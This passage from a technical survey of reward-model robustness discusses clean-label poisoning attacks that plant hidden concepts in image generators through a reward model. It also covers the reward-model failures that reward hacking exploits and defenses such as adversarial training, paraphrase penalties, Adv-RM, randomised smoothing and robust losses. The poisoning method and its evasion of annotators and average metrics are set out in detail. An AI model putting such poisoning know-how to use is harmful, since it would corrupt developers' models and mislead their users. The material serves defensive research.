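The search for these first images penalised large pixel changes instead of setting a fixed l_∞ limit. The reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to an RMS change of about 10/255 to 15/255, which is two to four times the RMS change in *The Alignment Illusion*, the version that Duan and colleagues revised in 2026, yet the average LPIPS was almost the same. This suggests that the LPIPS of these images mostly reflects the change in features that the attack is designed to produce, although the two sets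 of images may also differ in size or source.

For the revised version, they poisoned 2 percent of the pairs and tried l_∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The effect on the reward model peaked at 8/255. At that budget, the clean-label version had a larger effect than the label-controlled version on one measure.

In theory, a perfect attack would produce neither result, because the best attack at 32/255 is at least as strong as the best at 8/255. The fall could therefore mean that the search is faulty, as it would in a test of a finished model. It could also occur because the search only brings features closer together, while the attack's success can be measured only after training. An image that matches the target's features more closely isn't necessarily a better training example. Either way, the peak is a property of this attack and isn't evidence that a reward model is safer at 32/255.

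If the reward model receives an image only as features from a frozen encoder, an altered image with exactly the target's features is the same training example as the target. A perfect match would therefore perform as well as the label-controlled version, but no better. The altered images' small advantage at 8/255 may come from chance differences between training runs, or from features that overshoot the target's.

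### Would honest annotators supply the labels?

Clean-label poisoning works only if people choose the altered image of their own accord. In the blind study by Duan and colleagues, the majority chose the altered image in 91.7 percent of pairs. When the image visibly showed the target concept instead, the majority preferred it to the worse image in only 70.8 percent of pairs. Individual annotators chose the altered image 78 to 89 percent of the time and the one that visibly showed the concept 49 to 70 percent of the time.

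Out of 120 pairs for each version, the altered image won 110 and lost 10, and the open one won 85 and lost 35. Each lost pair trains the reward model toward the opposite of what the attacker wants. If every pair has equal influence, the attacker gains a net 100 pairs from the altered images and 50 from the open ones with unchanged labels. Hiding the concept therefore doubles the influence an attacker can have without changing any labels.

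The same figures show that the label-controlled version is a much milder form of tampering than its name suggests. Most annotators would have given 71 percent of its pairs the attacker's label anyway, so with 2 percent of the dataset poisoned, only about 0.6 percent of the labels would contradict the honest majority. The label-controlled version also adds new images, whereas the attacks that Wu and colleagues tested reverse labels on existing pairs. A 2 percent poisoning rate therefore represents different amounts of interference in the two studies.

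Looking at the pictures alone would not have exposed the label-controlled version either, since annotators flagged none of its images as anomalous.

A fair test of the perturbation also needs a version that adds random noise of the same size to the same pictures. BadReward's losing images are worse and also lack the target concept, so part of the effect could come from the choice of pairs rather than the altered pixels. Random noise would keep the pairs but remove the hidden signal. In the linear model, the effects of the noise would largely cancel. In a dataset of 13,000 pairs, the size used in 2025, 2 percent is 260 pairs. If 260 feature changes of equal size all point the same way, their sum is about 16 times as large as when they point in random directions. If the noise version came close to the real attack, the choice of pairs would explain most of the effect.

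### Which assumptions the attack rests on

In the 2025 version, Duan and colleagues say that the attacker knows neither the reward model nor the details of its training. But they compute the altered images with CLIP, a public network that represents images and text in a shared space, and the reward model they attack is a small network on top of a frozen CLIP. The attacker therefore doesn't need the trained weights, but does have to know or guess the encoder. With a different encoder, the hidden features might only partly survive. They might also fade if the developer trained the encoder along with the rest of the reward model, because training could then separate the two images' features.

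The attacker must also get both images of a pair into the annotation queue. This is plausible for a public dataset that accepts submissions, but much less so for a company that generates all the images itself. Label flipping, by contrast, works on images that the developer generated, but the attacker needs control over the annotators, their devices or the stored labels.

This kind of clean-label poisoning is harder to apply to text, because the attacker would have to find real wording that annotators like for one reason but that the model's features represent as something else.

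### From a false reward to a changed generator

The learned association extended beyond the poisoned prompts. In 2025, Duan and colleagues replaced the trigger words with synonyms, such as "elderly" for "old". The concept appeared 7 to 22 percentage points less often, but still 3.8 to 10.6 times as often as in images from the clean generators. New prompts that contained the original word gave mixed results. The rate at which glasses appeared fell only from 100 to 89 percent for one combination of generators, but from 80 to 34 percent for another.

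For the 2026 version, they trained each of two generators with DPO and with GRPO, with 2 percent of pairs poisoned and a budget of 8/255. DPO trains the generator directly on the pairs, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, uses the poisoned reward model's scores. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the concept, by majority vote of three automated judges.

| Trigger and concept | SDXL: clean | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5: clean | DPO | GRPO |
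|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3 | 52 | 61 | 5 | 41 | 93 |
| Attractive, black skin | 2 | 88 | 52 | 2 | 88 | 68 |
| CEO, bald | 5 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 92 | 65 |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9 | 79 | 86 | 6 | 97 | 90 |
| Old, eyeglasses | 27 | 97 | 84 | 8 | 92 | 88 |
| Cat, anime style | 4 | 83 | 53 | 0 | 16 | 2 |

With the same pair of budgets, the outcome ranges from 2 to 97 percent. Even the choice between DPO and GRPO can change it greatly, as it does for the concept "blood" on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Anyone who quotes an effect for "2 percent at 8/255" therefore also needs to name the concept, the generator and the training method.

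On prompts without a trigger, two automatic scores of image quality and fit to the prompt changed by at most 0.6 percent. As with the flipped labels, average scores over general use would not have revealed the attack.

The attack failed for anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that this generator hardly ever draws such cats, so the reward model rarely has one to score highly. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already produces occasionally. They report that the clean generator drew no anime-style cats in 256 images.

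That evidence is weaker than it seems, because zero in 256 images is compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, and the same generator started at only 1.6 percent for a concept that the attack did plant. But two older attacks fit the explanation. They poison the earlier stage in which a generator learns from example pictures, so the generator is trained on the concept directly and doesn't have to produce it by chance first. With the same cats and the same generator, they reached 52 and 63 percent.

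A generator that behaves normally is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is clean. After GRPO training, SDXL drew the cats in anime style 53 percent of the time, but a developer who had tested only Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have seen this only 2 percent of the time.

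## Making a reward model less sensitive

A developer whose reward model fails a test can change how the model learns, change how training uses its scores, or try to prove a limit on the damage. Each remedy addresses a particular failure and may do little about others. For example, a model that has learned to ignore typing errors can still give gibberish a high score.

### Training on the worst permitted change

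Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst version that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this for classifiers as a min-max problem, and the same form works for the Bradley-Terry loss. For a preferred response a and another response b, training looks for the parameters that minimise the average over all pairs of

max over ‖δ_a‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖δ_b‖ₚ ≤ ε of −log σ(r(a + δ_a) − r(b + δ_b))

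The loss falls as the margin rises, so the inner maximum is simply the loss at the smallest margin within the budget. To first order, with margin m and gradients g_a and g_b, it equals

−log σ(m − ε(‖g_a‖_q + ‖g_b‖_q))

Training can lower the worst-case loss by widening the margin or by flattening the score around the two responses. Suppose the margin is 2 and a perturbation within the budget can reduce it by at most 1.5. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the worst-case loss is 0.47. Training on the worst-case loss raises the pair's weight in the update from 0.12 to 0.38, so a pair that would otherwise have little effect continues to change the model.

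Finding the exact inner maximum is as hard in training as in testing, so developers approximate it. Tamber and colleagues start at a random point in an l_2 ball around the token embeddings, take one gradient step and add the resulting loss to the ordinary loss. They also trained on three kinds of altered text: simple character and word edits, token swaps chosen with the gradient, and an unrelated sentence inserted into the response. For these they add the penalty

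w · max(0, r(changed) − r(original))²

where w sets the strength. Only a rise in score counts. Their combined method uses the embedding step on every example and picks one of the three text changes at random for each response.

The table covers reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first three result columns show the percentage of 300 rejected responses whose score a search of up to 512 steps raised above that of the chosen response. The fourth shows the percentage of insertions that raised a chosen response's score, and the last shows average accuracy on two preference benchmarks.

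| Training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Embedding ball | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
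| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training in the embedding ball protected only 13 of the 300 responses from simple edits. Training on inserted sentences protected 25, although inserted sentences look quite different from simple edits. No method gave much protection against swaps that a language model had proposed as plausible in context, though the methods did make the search longer.

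How well training against one kind of change protects against others also depends on the type of model. In a reranker, which orders search results, stronger training on simple edits was associated with more successful sentence insertions (rank correlation 0.32), so a developer can't assume that a result for search models will hold for reward models.

The combined method lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and reduced the loss on unaltered held-out pairs from 0.184 to 0.177. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each method to minimise this held-out loss, so the improvement partly reflects that selection. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a stronger version of the combined method had a higher held-out loss than ordinary training.

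Those experiments used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained models' answers on 1,774 prompts. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the language model trained on the medium-strength hardened reward won 46.3 percent of comparisons against the one trained on the ordinary reward and lost 42.6 percent. With a penalty twice as strong, it won 46.1 percent and lost 39.9 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, and the language models trained on hardened rewards also tended to drift less. The gain is modest, and all the comparisons came from one automated judge.

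### Penalising score changes under paraphrase

For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues addressed rewording directly. They trained a reward model on responses with human ratings s, asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each response y as ỹ, and minimised the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The first term trains the model to match the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the two scores, with α = 10 in the main experiments. A control model used the same paraphrases as extra training examples, each with the original's rating, but without the penalty.

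The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and, after the arrow, on the altered ones.

| Category | Ordinary | Extra examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

In three categories, the penalty raised accuracy on the altered pairs by 3 to 4 points. For safety, it lowered accuracy on both the original and the altered pairs. Accuracy fell more on the original pairs, so the loss from the alterations shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points. Because this loss can shrink even when the model gets worse, a report should give both accuracies.

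The benefit extended to changes that weren't paraphrases, such as web addresses and typing errors. In difficult chat, the loss from these changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. Tamber and colleagues, however, found that training on paraphrases gave little protection against edits. This may be because they searched for edits that worked on the particular model. They also used different training data and chose the penalty's strength by held-out loss.

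Wu and colleagues then used their reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for further training. The penalised model led to better outputs than the ordinary one in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the outputs and had also written the paraphrases, so an independent judge would make this result more convincing.

The human ratings fix the scale of the scores in this loss. A Bradley-Terry loss constrains that scale less tightly, so a similar penalty could fall simply because all the scores shrank. Dividing score changes by the typical margin shows whether this has happened.

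### Turning high-scoring bad responses into training pairs

A search over unrestricted text can end far from every original text, where neither an l_p ball nor a paraphrase penalty constrains the score much. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, collects examples of such text on which the reward model fails and trains the model on them.

One method uses two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to maximise r₁ − λr₂, with λ well above 1, while keeping r₁ above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The language model learns to produce text that r₁ scores well and r₂ scores very badly. A filter keeps the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. Each becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, and an ordinary response that scores above average becomes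 the chosen one. The method adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and attacks that model in the next round. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

The failures differed between models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, Nemotron's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long text with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other, so a developer has to run the search on each reward model.

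With the hardened reward model, reinforcement learning kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventionally trained one. In the experiment with a simulated true reward, peak performance was only slightly higher, so the main gain was that performance held up afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent overall but fell by 1.1 points on ordinary chat. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Using far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final language model worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

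Nobody checks the new labels by hand. In the attacks on the three large models, human annotators confirmed that the adversarial response was worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases. If the training pairs resemble the last two sets, about a fifth of them may lack a clear human preference for the chosen response. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly. Such responses may remain even after a third attack fails.

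### Randomised smoothing and its l_2 radius

None of these training methods guarantees a worst case. Randomised smoothing does, but for a modified version of the model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarise the method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. If a decision between two options wins with probability p, it cannot change within an l_2 distance of

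radius = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For a preference pair in which only b may change, the tester adds noise to b, and p is the chance that a still scores higher.

Suppose s is 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a wins against all of 1,000 noisy copies of b. With 99 percent confidence, p is at least 0.9954, which gives a radius of 0.65. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that radius covers a change of only 0.43/255 to every value. A change within an l_∞ budget of 8/255 can have an l_2 size of up to 12.2. Certifying that budget with the same vote would take s ≈ 4.7, more than four times the pixel range, and that much noise would obscure almost all of the picture.

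A similar bound holds for a score. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages v over the noise, an l_2 change of size ε can raise that average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + ε/s). With v = 0.30 and ε = s, the limit is 0.68. If the reward is unbounded, the developer must first map it to a fixed range. For both decisions and scores, the guarantee covers the smoothed version, so the developer has to deploy that version and run hundreds or thousands of evaluations per output. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings, so hardly any points in the certified ball correspond to real text, as in an embedding test.

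### Radii for weights and for scores

Ono and colleagues calculate a different radius, for changes to the reward model's final layer. In the kind of reinforcement learning they study, a language model writes a group of responses to one prompt. The advantage A of a response is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

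Let the score be w·h plus a constant, where h lists the features that the network extracts and w holds the final layer's weights. Write h̄ for the group's average features. Changing w by u changes the advantage by u·(h − h̄), which is at most ‖u‖₂‖h − h̄‖₂. The smallest change to the weights that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖₂

Two responses with the same advantage of 0.6 can have different radii. If their features lie at distances of 3 and 12 from the average, the radii are 0.2 and 0.05. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the radius and ε is now a budget for the weights. With ε = 0.1, the first response's advantage falls to 0.3 and the second's becomes −0.6.

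On summaries written by the small language model Pythia 1B, the method raised the win rate against human-written references from 21.0 to 60.0 percent, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary training had peaked at 55.8 percent before collapsing, so stopping it at the right moment would have recovered most of the gain. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the method did no better than ordinary training, reaching 66.0 percent compared with 66.9 percent. It added negligible running time.

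The formula doesn't directly cover altered inputs, so Ono and colleagues tested whether Δ predicts stability under input noise. They took eight responses to each of 500 prompts, added random noise to the embeddings ten times, and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Δ, and 0.72 when the noise was added to all the model's parameters. Responses with larger radii were usually more stable, but the correlation doesn't make Δ a safe distance in embedding space, and random noise is a much weaker test than a search for damaging changes. A large advantage is also harder to reverse regardless of the features, which could account for part of the correlation. Δ can overstate robustness even to changes across the whole model, because Ono and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the first-order radius for all the parameters.

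*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) puts an l_p ball around the scores rather than the inputs or the weights. For each prompt, the scores of all possible responses form one vector r̂, and the true score vector t can be any vector with ‖t − r̂‖ₚ ≤ δ. Here δ is a budget, not a perturbation. Suppose three responses score (2.0, 1.5, 0). With an l_1 budget of 0.6, the true scores of the same unchanged responses could be (2.0, 2.1, 0), which ranks the second response first.

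The method sets each response's probability to limit the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the average true score and the best score available under the same t. If the language model gives the three responses with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the worst case raises the first score to 2.6, making the average 2.38 and the regret 0.22. As the budget grows, the best policy spreads its probability over more responses. In the paper's experiments, the method's peak score on a separate reference reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for standard GRPO and 0.79 for a method that maximises the worst-case reward.

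If a reward model has Lipschitz bound K, an input change of at most ε moves each score by at most Kε, so a limit on input changes also limits score changes. But allowing for scores that are wrong by up to 0.6 does not by itself establish an input distance within which the score must stay within 0.6 of its original value.

### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Robust preference losses reduce the influence of wrong labels. Let ℓ(m) be the loss on a pair with margin m, and suppose that a fraction η of the labels flip at random. The expected loss is then

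(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m)

Some losses are symmetric, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant C. The expected loss then becomes (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηC. As long as η is below one half, the parameters that minimise it are the same as without the flips. The Bradley-Terry loss is not symmetric, but ℓ(m) = 1 − σ(m) is. If η is known, a developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and correct it:

corrected loss = ((1 − η)ℓ(m) − ηℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2η)

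Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels.

The symmetric loss also limits how much a single label can affect an update. When a label contradicts the model by a margin of 4, the pair's weight in the update is 0.98 under the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.018 under the symmetric one. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model learns from it very slowly.

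Targeted flips break the assumption of a constant flip rate. In the earlier example with 76 flips, the promoted response ends up with 88 wins and 12 losses. A symmetric loss gives 88ℓ(m) + 12ℓ(−m) = 76ℓ(m) + 12C, which is still lowest when the promoted response ranks above its rivals. Correcting for the average flip rate of 0.25 percent would not help much either.

These losses may not help with altered inputs, because they depend only on the scores at the training responses. Two reward models with the same margins on every training pair have the same robust loss, even if one is ten times as steep between those responses. The losses also fail against clean-label poisoning, which leaves no wrong labels to correct. Adversarial training addresses altered inputs but treats every label as true, so on a flipped pair it trains the model to keep the false preference under every perturbation within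 the budget.

### When stability hides a wrong answer

The main objection to hardening is that some small changes should change the score. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, the preferred response is "408" and the other is "418". If the budget is large enough to turn either answer into the other, an attacker can swap them and change the margin from m to −m. The worst-case loss is at least log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at m = 0, so adversarial training would push the two answers towards the same score. Adding the ordinary loss with equal weight doesn't prevent this, because the sum is at least 4.04 at a margin of 4 but can be as low as 1.39 at a margin of zero.

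A continuous budget must be less than half the distance between the two answers, because otherwise the attacker can move both to the midpoint. Embedding budgets are usually far smaller than that, but a budget of one token or character edit is not, because a single edit can change a correct digit to a wrong one.

The one-sided penalty that Tamber and colleagues use avoids part of the problem because it ignores falls in score, such as the one that should follow from changing a correct "408" to "418". But it still penalizes deserved rises. If correcting "418" to "408" raises the score by 4, the penalty is 16w. Random edits rarely make that correction, but a gradient-guided search looks for the token that raises the score most, which in a good reward model could well be the right digit. Developers can avoid this by checking altered answers for accidental corrections before training on them.

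A paraphrase penalty treats score increases and decreases alike, so it depends on accurate paraphrases. If the Bradley-Terry loss includes the penalty with α = 10, and the paraphraser miscopies "408" as "418" in 3 percent of cases, training minimises log(1 + e^−m) + 0.3m² for this pair, where m is the margin between the two scores. The best margin is only 0.59, which makes the model's predicted probability that people prefer the correct answer 0.64.

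The experiments are consistent with some loss of this kind but don't separate it from other causes. The paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories, including by 4.2 points on difficult chat, where the differences between responses are subtle. Wu and colleagues say the original accuracy may be inflated, because models can exploit accidental patterns such as the format of the answer. Both explanations could be partly right.

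Hardening a reward model against small input changes can also make it worse at detecting small errors. A test for this would score pairs of answers that differ only in a digit, a unit or a "not", along with harmless rewordings of the same answers. Suppose hardening reduces the typical score shift under rewording from 1 to 0.5, but also reduces the margin between "408" and "418" from 4 to 1.5. The scores are steadier, but the model has become worse at spotting the wrong digit relative to the rewording shift, because the margin has fallen from four times that shift to three times.

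### Remedies, evidence and costs

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined adversarial training | Small edits and inserted sentences | Tamber and colleagues: success of simple edits fell from 93.3 to 62.7%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time | 0.4 points of accuracy, and extra computation in training |
| Paraphrase penalty | Rewording and reformatting | Wu and colleagues: accuracy on altered pairs rose in three of four categories | 1.7 to 5.7 points of accuracy on original pairs |
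| Adv-RM | Bad responses with high scores | *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*: reinforcement learning stayed useful for two to three times as many steps | Three times the computation, and some doubtful labels |
| Randomised smoothing | Input changes within an l_2 radius | Proof for the smoothed model | Many evaluations per output, and a tiny radius per pixel on large images |
| Weighting by advantage-sign radius | Training on unreliable scores | Ono and colleagues: large gain on one small model, none on another | Almost no extra time, but the reward model stays as sensitive as before |
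| Regret-based training | Reward scores that are wrong by a limited amount | Wang, Liu and Blanchet: peak reference score of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO | Less weight on the top-scoring response, and no protection against altered inputs |
| Symmetric or corrected preference loss | Randomly flipped labels | Derivation for a constant flip rate | Slow learning from badly ranked pairs (symmetric), or a flip rate to estimate (corrected) |
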